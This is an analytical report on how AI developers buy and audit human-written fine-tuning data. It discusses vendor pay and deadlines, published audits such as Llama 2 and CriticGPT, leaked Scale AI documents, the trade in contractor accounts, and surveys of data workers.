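Developers also choose terms to suit the task. Hourly pay makes most sense when the work involves a lot of reading or research that a reviewer can't easily verify, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would suggest. Those tasks also give people more opportunities to make mistakes, so datasets written for hourly pay could contain more errors than others even if hourly pay reduced errors on every task.

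OpenAI repeatedly used hourly pay and close contact, which suggests that its researchers found the combination worthwhile. They had tried outsourcing quality control and were dissatisfied with the result. But they were supervising dozens of people, and a chat room or a video call would be much harder to organise for the roughly 30,000 people Mercor pays.

SQuALITY comes closest to comparing two pay schemes on the same task. Besides the Upwork writers, Wang and colleagues employed seven undergraduates at $20 an hour, without bonuses because the students' contracts didn't allow them. The researchers judged the Upwork writers' answers slightly better. But they had hired only the top third of Upwork applicants after a practice task, and many of those writers had experience in copywriting or editing. The students came from a smaller, less experienced pool, and the researchers periodically checked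 their work themselves.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference in quality may have come from more selective hiring on Upwork. Randomly assigning the Upwork writers to the two schemes would have tested the bonuses better.

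## What audits found in purchased and reviewed data

Developers can also judge a vendor's arrangements by auditing the answers it delivers, which can reveal problems the vendor's own reviewers missed. Meta provides the most direct evidence, having described how it bought and checked the demonstrations for one of its models. Other developers' accounts are less direct because they cover checks on ratings, labels and test questions rather than demonstrations.

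### The demonstrations Meta bought for Llama 2

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained its publicly released chat models. Meta started with existing collections of instructions and answers but found that many lacked variety and quality, especially for training a model to hold a conversation. It therefore set aside millions of third-party examples and had vendors collect new ones. Results improved notably with this much smaller set, and Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540.

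This doesn't prove that the vendors' answers were more accurate, because the new examples differed from the old ones in style and number as well as quality. Short answers to exam questions could all be correct and still teach a chat model the wrong style.

Touvron and colleagues also observed that models could perform markedly differently depending on which vendor or annotation platform had supplied the data. They concluded that developers need to check data even when they buy it from a vendor. They don't name the vendors, explain how they compared them, or report the size of the differences, the writers' pay or the time allowed for each answer. Pay and deadlines could explain part of the difference, but so could recruitment, instructions or the choice of prompts.

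Meta screened people before they wrote any demonstrations. Candidates had to pass four tests:

| Test | Pass mark |
| --- | --- |
| Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, in 50 minutes | 90% on the first part and an average of 4 on the other two |
| 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, including two written answers | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
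| 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| Written answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average score above 4 |

These tests select people who write clearly and share Meta's standards. They don't seem to have measured how well someone can research an unfamiliar question, and the last test let candidates choose the prompts they found easiest. In the sample demonstrations that Meta published, the writer also wrote the prompt, which makes it possible to avoid questions that would take an hour of research.

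A team of content managers then read the demonstrations and approved the ones Meta would use. An approved answer had to be consistent with the conversation so far, follow the prompt's instructions, contain no writing errors and avoid several kinds of harmful content. Content managers could fix small problems with grammar, structure or style themselves. If an answer needed major changes, they rejected it and wrote feedback on how to improve it.

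Meta had told writers to be truthful, but truthfulness isn't one of the four criteria for approval. The accountant's answer to the baker could meet all four even if the insurance premium in it was a guess. Content managers may have looked up doubtful claims anyway, but a reviewer who followed the list would mostly enforce qualities they could judge from the text alone.

### What a comparison of 180 answers can show

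To check the data, Touvron and colleagues closely compared the human answers in 180 examples with answers from the fine-tuned model. They were surprised to find that the model's answers were often as good as the handwritten ones. Meta therefore shifted its annotation effort towards preference judgements.

If the 180 examples were a random sample and the model matched or beat the human answers on about half of them, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to support the word "often" but not to compare vendors, because with 36 examples from each of five vendors, the margin for each would be about 16 points. The sample could also miss rare errors. Even if all 180 human answers had no serious mistakes, up to 1.7% of the full set, or about 460 demonstrations, could still have contained one.

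Touvron and colleagues don't say how they chose the 180 examples, how often the model's answer was better, or whether the judges knew which answers people had written. They also don't say whether the model had already trained on these examples, including the human answers that its own were compared with.

The tie between the model's answers and the human ones could mean that the model was good, that the human answers were mediocre, or both. It doesn't prove that the writers were careless, because a fine-tuned model can surpass its demonstrations, as Ye and colleagues found. Comparing quality also wouldn't show whether writers had pasted in AI text, since a pasted answer would probably look about as good as the model's own.

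The comparison is still useful for deciding what to buy. A developer could repeat it for each type of prompt and pay for demonstrations only where people still write better answers than the model.

### Errors in answers that people had rated flawless

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to critique computer code and used to look for errors that human raters had missed. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, recorded what they had done, and then rated several critiques of the altered code. CriticGPT learned to write the kinds of critique that the contractors rated highly.

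The researchers then ran CriticGPT on a large subset of the ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks didn't involve code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the help of the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. The researchers confirmed hundreds of errors this way, but they don't report the exact number or how many answers they examined.

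In the other 76% of cases, some critiques may have identified real but minor faults, and contractors may have wrongly dismissed others. CriticGPT did sometimes invent problems, and in the code experiments it invented them much more often than people did. But McAleese and colleagues don't report how many of its critiques in this audit were false alarms.

In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers that a first contractor had called flawless. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, whereas the 6% seems to cover flawless-rated answers in general, so the difference doesn't show that critiques made reviewers four times as effective. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the flawless-rated answers, the confirmed errors would amount to 6% of the total, the same share that second contractors found without help. If it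 flagged 80%, they would amount to 19%.

Even by the lower figure, the next reader judged about one in 17 "flawless" answers to have a serious fault. Either reader could have been wrong, but a developer who relies on one person's approval will probably accept a fair number of bad answers.

ChatGPT had probably written most of these answers, so the audit is evidence of mistakes in rating rather than in writing. This makes it more relevant to the people who review the accountant's answer than to the accountant.

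The code experiments also suggest that giving reviewers plenty of time isn't always enough. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code and consult manuals, yet they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. The inserted bugs were harder to find than ChatGPT's own, so the contractors would probably have done better on ordinary work.

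Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more thorough reviews than they did alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's. A current model would probably help more, since CriticGPT is more than two years old.

The researchers could also predict which critiques were most likely to reveal a real problem, using a program trained on the contractors' ratings. A developer could use these predictions to decide which demonstrations to check first. The developer would find more errors per hour this way, but would still need a random sample to estimate how common errors are in the whole batch.

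### How recent projects check a vendor's work

A developer can also check a vendor while the work is under way. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model that takes a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outlines every matching object in an image. The training data came partly from people who checked and corrected outlines. Meta's researchers checked the work of both the vendor's annotators and its quality team, met the vendor every week and told it about common mistakes. The vendor set the annotators' hourly wage.

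Weekly feedback works well for errors that many people repeat. If the vendor's quality staff have misunderstood an instruction, they will approve the same mistake from everyone, and checking individual annotators more strictly won't help. Correcting the staff's misunderstanding can fix the problem for the whole project.

Meta's checkers also decided separately whether each outline was good enough and then whether any matching object was missing. Meta sent images with missing objects to people who could add them. A vendor could review the baker's answer in the same way, with one check of its claims and another for omissions such as the van's resale value. Readers can easily overlook an omission if they only look for mistakes in what is there.

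Meta later trained models on people's decisions to accept or reject outlines, and used these models for both checks. This roughly doubled the pace of the work and let people concentrate on the hardest cases.

A developer may also want a standard independent of the vendor. In *MENLO* (2025), Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues at Meta had people rate how natural AI answers sounded in 47 language varieties. A vendor supplied three annotators per language. Meta also hired one expert for each of 43 languages, trained the experts closely and had them rate some of the same answers. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find serious errors and blind spots, wrote quality reports on the vendor and held weekly sessions with its annotators.

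Agreement among the vendor's annotators can't reveal a mistake they all share, but an outside expert's rating can. Whitehouse and colleagues don't report how often the vendor's ratings differed from the experts', so it is unclear how many mistakes this comparison found. Expert review would cost more for demonstrations than for ratings, because the expert would have to check each answer's claims.

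Vendors also publish accounts of their own checks. In *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025), Meena, Skubisz and colleagues describe a project at the vendor Centific in which annotators marked names, bank details and other personal information in over 40,000 texts from 13 countries and regions. The labels were meant for fine-tuning, but the annotators didn't have to write answers.

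At least two people labelled each text, and an expert reviewer could choose the final label if they disagreed too much. Reviewers examined every flagged case in a small pilot and 50–80% of disagreements during training. In the main phase, they reviewed only 10–15% of the data because review was slow and expensive.

Accuracy mostly rose from the pilot to the main phase, even though reviewers checked a smaller share of the work. In texts from Portugal, annotators correctly found and classified 2% of the personal information in the pilot and 97% in the main phase, by a strict measure. Accuracy fell slightly for three of the 13 groups of texts. These results are consistent with the idea that a vendor can check heavily at first and less once people have learned the task.

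The evidence for that idea is weak, though. The Portuguese pilot had only 25 to 30 texts. Centific also retrained annotators, kept improving its instructions and admitted only people who scored at least 85% on a test. The accuracy figures cover only texts that a reviewer examined, and the reviewer set the correct answer by choosing the best submission and adjusting it if necessary. Comparing the annotators' work with labels made from scratch would probably have shown lower accuracy. And if two annotators missed the same passport number, there was no disagreement to alert the reviewer.

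Meena and colleagues showed how a vendor can improve its labels, but they left measuring the effect on fine-tuned models to future work.

*Aegis2.0* (2025), which labelled text for AI safety, combined random checks with time for self-correction. Two or three times a week, project leads rechecked 15 random items, and often more, from every 100 that three annotators had completed. They sent each annotator the corrections with brief explanations. Between batches, annotators had at least one full workday to correct their own labels. Setting aside this time lets people reread old work without losing time for new items, whereas writers paid by the piece normally lose that time and earn nothing for rereading.

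### What staged review caught in two test sets

Two recent projects published item-by-item records of their review. Both produced test sets for measuring models rather than fine-tuning data. Test-set creators have a strong reason to be careful, because a wrong reference answer can cause a model's correct answer to be marked wrong, so the review in these projects was probably better than what most purchased demonstrations receive.

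In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) collected 9,045 factual questions whose answers are lists, such as an artist's award-nominated songs. One of 44 annotators wrote each question and answer from a Wikipedia table, and a second annotator checked it, approving 39% of submissions without comment. Another 51% needed minor corrections, mostly to typing errors or phrasing, and the team discarded the remaining 10% because they needed too much work. At least one more person verified each correction.

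The researchers then compared 481 of the finished answers with their source tables and found errors in eight, or 1.7%. The 95% confidence interval is 0.8% to 3.2%, so the full set probably contains about 70 to 290 faulty questions. Most of the errors came from ambiguous wording rather than false facts.

If the discarded items were the only seriously defective ones that reviewers noticed, reviewers caught 10 per 100 submissions and missed about 1.5, a catch rate of roughly 87%. This estimate is rough because the two figures may not describe the same kinds of fault, and the auditors could have missed some errors.

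Reviewers of demonstrations would probably do worse than ListQA's reviewers, who could open the table that each answer came from. An answer to the baker, by contrast, draws on insurance quotes, tax rules and assumptions about repairs. ListQA's low error rate is therefore better evidence for requiring writers to supply their sources than for staged review in general.

*FINCH* (2025), which is closer to the accountant's work, contains 172 finance and accounting tasks based on real spreadsheets, emails and reports, many of them from the energy company Enron. Five experts prepared the tasks and their reference solutions, and usually two people reviewed each one. The experts also used two AI models to flag possible problems, which a person then verified. About 40% of the tasks were revised at least once, and more than 20 went through three or more rounds of review. The work took over 700 expert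 hours, or about four hours per task.

The 40% is the share of tasks that needed changes, so it doesn't show how many errors remained afterwards. It also isn't directly comparable with the share of ListQA items that needed changes, since most of those changes were trivial. But the figure suggests that experienced people often fail to get complicated financial work right the first time. If a vendor approves nearly every such answer at the first reading, a developer should ask how carefully the reviewers are checking.

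### Why a low rejection rate can mislead

Reviewers reject few answers when the writers are good, but also when the reviewers miss most of the defects. Suppose two vendors each receive 1,000 answers from their writers and reject 40:

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defective answers submitted | 50 | 400 |
| Share of defective answers that reviewers catch | 80% | 10% |
| Answers rejected | 40 | 40 |
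| Defective answers among the 960 accepted | 10 | 360 |

Both vendors can truthfully report a rejection rate of 4%, but about 1% of the answers Vendor A delivers are defective, compared with 37.5% of Vendor B's. Vendor B may also be cheaper, because it can hurry its writers and reviewers without changing the rejection rate the developer sees.

The rejection rate also depends on whether reviewers can edit answers. Meta's content managers could fix small faults themselves, and the ListQA team corrected about five times as many items as it discarded. A vendor that allows editing will usually reject fewer answers than one that doesn't, even if their writers are equally good.

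A change in the rejection rate over time is hard to interpret. If rejections fall from 15% to 4% in a month, the writers may have learned the standard, or the worst ones may have left. The reviewers may also have grown tired, come under pressure to finish the batch or started to trust writers they recognise.

### What a blind re-audit would add

To check whether answers were accepted because they were well written or because review was weak, a developer can have new people recheck a random mix of accepted and rejected answers. The developer doesn't tell these auditors which answers were accepted, because knowing could make them too trusting or too suspicious.

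Suppose the auditors read all 40 rejected answers from a third vendor and a random 100 of the 960 accepted ones. They find defects in 32 of the rejected answers and 12 of the accepted ones. At that rate, about 115 of the 960 accepted answers are defective, so the vendor's reviewers caught 32 of roughly 147 defective answers, or 22%. The reviewers also rejected eight sound answers, which could cost careful writers money.

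The auditors read only 100 accepted answers, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 32%. That range is still narrow enough to show that these reviewers are much weaker than Vendor A's. At $90 per full check, the audit would cost $12,600, about 8% of the $150,000 cost of writing 1,000 answers.

The auditors need enough time and expertise to find what the original reviewers missed. If they also spend only five minutes on each answer, they will overlook the same guessed premiums and make the vendor look better than it is. The 6% that OpenAI's second contractors marked down may be an underestimate for this reason. Planted errors, which Yin and colleagues proposed for motivating reviewers, could also test the auditors.

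Keeping a copy of each answer from before review would also help, like the copies of image outlines that Rädsch and colleagues used. If the vendor also assigned pay, time limits and the number of reviews at random, and recorded them for each answer, the developer could compare error rates under different terms.

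## Reports from workers, surveys and leaked vendor documents

Outsiders learn about vendors' terms mainly from workers and leaked documents. These reports describe things that experimenters rarely see, such as people working off the clock or using someone else's account. However, many of the workers rated AI answers instead of writing their own, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. The reports also rarely include error counts for the work.

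### Spam in an expert programme

Between March 2023 and April 2024, the vendor Scale AI ran a programme called Bulba Experts to help train Google's AI. Blum's *Internal docs*, published in the magazine Inc. in 2025, reports on the programme using Scale's own documents. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises the findings.

Scale intended the programme for authorities in their fields, but contractors flooded it with what the company called spam. Scale defined spam as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". This definition includes mistakes as well as shortcuts, so a count of spam would overstate the amount of cheating.

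Clients required certain degrees for some projects, but a former manager who reviewed contributors' work told Inc. that nobody checked that contributors had them. According to former contractors, many spammers still got paid because Scale had too few people to catch them all. Some of those it caught came back using a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

The manager also recalled that the staff who assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into the team. If each had submitted ten items a day, reviewing every item for just five minutes would have taken 667 hours a day, or the full working day of 83 reviewers. People can paste text much faster than anyone can check it, so admitting contributors carelessly can overwhelm a review process that would otherwise work.

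Scale's countermeasures were crude. It advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, an AI-text detector, and memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from countries including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Gold reports that Remotasks, a Scale subsidiary, cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan in March 2024. Country bans exclude honest writers, and determined spammers can get around them with a VPN.

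TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale left files on thousands of its contractors publicly accessible. Some files labelled workers "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and some listed workers as "mistakenly banned".

Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The claim about safeguards could be true even if the contractors' accounts are too, because a vendor can pay for spam and delete it later. The published details don't include the share of submissions that were spam or the share that reached Google. But if spammers keep their pay, they have little reason to stop, and the vendor depends entirely on its filters.

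### Rewriting Bard's answers

Business Insider obtained other documents about Scale's work for Google. They described contractors comparing answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, with ChatGPT's and rewriting Bard's. The reported bonus was 15%. Both companies issued denials.

A rewritten answer can serve as a demonstration, so this is closer to the baker's case than most leaked material is. The bonus was much closer to the size that made no difference in the typo experiments than to the sizes that did. If contractors earned it by beating ChatGPT's answer, the comparison would also have favoured differences that a judge can see quickly, such as added detail. A contractor who could see ChatGPT's answer could borrow from it and polish the result.

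That would be a particular problem if Google wanted to correct specific weaknesses. The files TechRepublic describes included at least seven confidential manuals for Google projects. The manuals explained problems, such as Bard's difficulty with complex questions, and how contractors should address them. Google declined to comment on the files.

In 2023, a person rating answers for Google saw an answer that began "As of my knowledge cutoff in September 2021", a phrase associated with GPT-4. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reports that Google denied training Bard on ChatGPT data. The phrase doesn't disprove this. Raters didn't know where the answers came from, so this one may have come from ChatGPT and been included for comparison.

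### Accounts for sale

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in verified European accounts on platforms including Prolific and Scale's Outlier. Buyers can work under the name, location and credentials of someone who has already passed screening. More careful degree checks would not have solved Scale's problem if the people who passed them could sell their accounts.

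Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups offering real and fake accounts. About 40 were removed for breaking Facebook's rules. Sellers also used WhatsApp and Telegram. Vendors prohibit these sales and have safeguards against them, but fraudulent and duplicate accounts persist. The number of groups doesn't show how much work buyers do, since some sellers take the money and deliver nothing.

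The trade in accounts weakens deterrence as well as screening. In the earlier spot-check example, a 4% chance of losing the $10 fee and $140 in future work just offset the $6 a writer gained by hurrying. If a banned writer can buy another account for $60 and start again at once, a ban costs only about $60. The expected penalty is then 4% of $70, or $2.80, less than half the $6 gain.

When an account is sold, the vendor can no longer tell whether the person writing is qualified. The buyer might be more capable than the original owner, as when a qualified accountant in an excluded country buys an account. If several people share an account, its quality record averages their work and may not accurately describe any of them. A reviewer could test the person who is actually writing by discussing a recent answer with them live, although this would take up the reviewer's time.

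### Three minutes to check an answer

For the 2023 article on Bard, Alba spoke to six Google contract workers and saw documents describing their tasks. Contractors at companies such as Appen and Accenture could earn as little as $14 an hour. Some had only three minutes to audit an answer. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* reports limits as short as 60 seconds, citing Insider.

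Most of these workers judged AI answers rather than writing them, so their deadlines are better evidence about review than about writing. At 240 words a minute, reading a 500-word answer takes just over two minutes, which leaves less than one minute for checking it. That might be enough to notice a missing table, but it is probably too little to check claims about state laws or doses of medicine, which were among the topics.

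The written guidelines required little research. Raters had to look out for misleading content, but they could rely on what they knew or a quick web search and didn't need to do "a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. One sample answer dated Michael Jackson's film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and the guidelines classed this as a minor error. A rater who accepted this error was following instructions. Stricter spot checks would not have changed this, because the checker would have applied the same rule.

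Ed Stackhouse, an Appen worker, warned the US Congress that the speed required of workers could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". Stackhouse also said that an automated system flagged people for taking too long, which Google disputed. Google added that some workers rated tone or presentation rather than accuracy, that ratings didn't directly change Bard's output, and that it had other ways to improve accuracy. Google's reply is fair for workers who rated only tone, but other workers said they often had to decide whether an answer contained verifiable evidence.

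Similar complaints appeared two years later at GlobalLogic, another firm that rates answers for Google. The Guardian interviewed ten current and former employees for a report reproduced in Casilli (2025), *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, and some of them described shortened task times. Ten interviews are too few to show how common the problem was. The experiments on deadlines suggest that shorter limits would do the most harm where raters had to look something up.

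Alba also describes Accenture workers on the Bard project who did write answers. They might write a poem about dragons in Shakespearean style one day and debug computer code the next. People familiar with the work said the job was to file as many responses as possible each day. Because that target has no upper limit, a writer who finishes early gains no time to revise. Running the code would expose some of the errors that hurried workers made, but a dull poem could pass. The article doesn't give the error rate for either kind of work.

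### A survey of US data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a report by the Communications Workers of America, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15. The union's Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity conducted both. The survey covered data work in general, not only writing demonstrations.

The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. At the median pay and hours, a worker who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns less than $12 for each hour at the computer. That worker has a strong reason to finish as many tasks as possible when they appear.

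Many workers had an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of them felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Most respondents (87%) said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The report also lists unpaid training time and unclear quality scores among workers' problems.

The lack of training could matter as much as the lack of time. An accountant who has never seen the project's standard for a cost table won't necessarily produce a better one with another half hour. If a vendor doesn't pay people to read instructions, they have a reason to skim. Longer instructions, which helped so much in the medical imaging study, would then make little difference.

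AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found unpaid training and meetings at Outlier too. Its reporters contacted over 200 data workers and interviewed more than 50, most of whom wrote prompts or evaluated answers. Their work is closer to demonstration writing than that of the workers in the union's sample, but it is not the same.

A union that campaigns for better conditions probably reaches dissatisfied workers more easily than satisfied ones. The margin of error for the 87% doesn't account for that bias. It would be about 5 percentage points if the 160 respondents were a random sample of US data workers. Workers' opinions about deadlines are also only indirect evidence of accuracy, because some people may do accurate work while feeling rushed, and others may not notice their own mistakes.

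### Shrinking targets for specialists

Companies still recruit people to write demonstrations, even as projects have become more specialised. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) quotes a Mercor recruiting email from November 2026 that sought generalists to "write prompts and reference answers" and grade model output. In the same month, Malone (2026) reported in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* that platforms were recruiting specialists at $100 an hour or more, far above the pay of workers in the union's survey.

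Higher pay has not removed time pressure. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers at Mercor and other vendors, and nearly all said that as projects continued, demands rose, time allowances shrank and pay fell. One worker moved to a nearly identical project that paid $8 an hour less. She also had to find prompts that the model failed on, with no extra time.

A retail expert who wrote prompts of this kind had her target time cut from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots how to make her prompt harder for a model to answer. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the prompt sounded AI-generated and, if it did, to make it sound more human. This is only one person's account, but it links a shorter target to a specific shortcut. Measured rates of AI-written submissions don't show why people used AI.

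A television producer on another Mercor project read instructions with the clock off so that he would seem faster. When he passed the target time, he stopped the clock and finished the task unpaid. Suppose a writer on $45 an hour spends five hours on a task with a target of three and a half, and records only the target time. The writer receives $157.50, or $31.50 for each hour worked. The vendor's records list the task as finished in three and a half hours, which makes the next cut in the target time look reasonable.

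The producer also noticed that people who said they had gone over the target on a hard task were sometimes gone the next day. Whatever the reason, other workers could learn from this to hide how hard a task was. A vendor needs that information to set realistic targets.

Dzieza traces much of the pressure to how developers buy data. A developer receives a batch, tests its effect on the model and changes the instructions. If the new instructions make each task take longer, the vendor's original cost estimate is too low. The vendor then cuts pay or tries to speed up the work, so time limits can tighten just as the work becomes harder.

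Improvements in the models can have the same effect. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics used to submit three or four sets of grading criteria a week, but late in 2025 he was lucky to complete one, because the models could answer nearly everything he asked. A fixed weekly target would have become much harder for him to meet.

### Monitoring and layers of review

Insightful, the monitoring software at Mercor, tracked the producer's work to the second. Time it classed as unproductive could be deducted from his pay, and if he typed nothing for a few minutes, he was asked in a message whether he was working. Vendors say they need such software to record hours accurately and prevent AI use.

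Like checks on pasting, the software can penalise careful work, because an accountant who spends ten minutes reading the terms of a van lease types nothing. Recording the research, as in WebGPT, would avoid this. The software also can't record what people do after they turn it off, as the retail expert did.

Outlier workers described another program, Hubstaff, which could take screenshots of the websites they visited. In the Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, a Scale source said the company used Hubstaff to pay people accurately, not to monitor them actively. The dispute continued in late 2026, when Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* covered accusations that Scale was spying on its trainers.

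Projects can also have many layers of checking. Some of Dzieza's interviewees wrote the criteria for a good answer, others graded those criteria, and others used the criteria to grade chatbot answers or write an ideal answer. A mistake in the criteria, such as leaving out the van's resale value, can therefore pass through several stages.

Workers often couldn't find out what went wrong, either. They complained of managers who gave contradictory instructions, and one manager answered a request for guidance with a cartoonish picture of a corgi and the words "Use your judgment". On the platform of Surge AI, another vendor, people could lose all their tasks without an explanation, which gave them no way to learn which mistakes to avoid. One former worker never learned whether his quality had slipped.

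### Cancelled projects and lower pay

The worker whose pay later fell by $8 an hour had her first Mercor project paused two days after she started and cancelled a few days after that. Two days is little time to learn a project's standards. An accountant who needs ninety minutes per answer could write about ten in two eight-hour days, and if the vendor took a week to send an expert's comments, they would arrive too late to help.

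In *I Work in Hollywood*, Fowler (2026) describes turning to AI training after a colleague mentioned rates of $150 an hour for writers. According to Longreads, companies hired and dismissed Fowler on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

Sudden cancellations also make high pay a weaker reason to take care, since writers have less future income to protect. Confidentiality agreements further reduce the incentive, because writers can't easily cite good work on one project when applying for another.

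The largest reported pay cut affected people who tagged Instagram videos for Meta, not writers. In November 2025, Mercor ended their project, Musen, and offered workers a new one, Nova. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that more than 5,000 people worked on Musen at its peak and that Nova paid $16 an hour, $5 less than Musen. Mercor called the information inaccurate but didn't say which part. A worker told Dzieza that Nova was exactly the same job, but without the help channels or team leaders.

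Yin, Chen and Sun's tests of bonus cuts give some reason to expect worse work after such a change, but the Nova workers lost hourly pay rather than a bonus, and they lost support at the same time. Neither article compares the accuracy of the tags before and after the change.

### From complaints to error rates

Dzieza interviewed about one person for every thousand Mercor workers, and some of the interviewees worked for other vendors. People who are content and busy have less reason to break a confidentiality agreement. Even so, not everyone was doing badly, and one playwright earned $10,000 a month. Mercor's spokesperson said that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job from project work. That could explain much of the anger about cancellations, but not why target times fell.

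The complaints about time are more credible because they come from different companies over several years, and because Bloomberg saw documents containing the deadlines. The effect on the data is harder to judge. Under similar pressure, the television producer worked for free, which may preserve quality, while the retail expert used chatbots, which could put AI text into data sold as human work. A reporter could describe both projects as equally stressful even if one delivered much better data.

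A vendor could measure the effect of a shorter time target using work it already has. If a project's target fell from eight hours to three and a half, experts who didn't know which target applied could recheck 50 items from each period. If the share of defective items had risen from 10% to 30%, a comparison of this size would detect the rise about 70% of the time. The experts would have to compare prompts of similar difficulty, because the work often became harder as the target fell. The vendor would also have to ask writers how long each item actually took, without penalising them for the answer.
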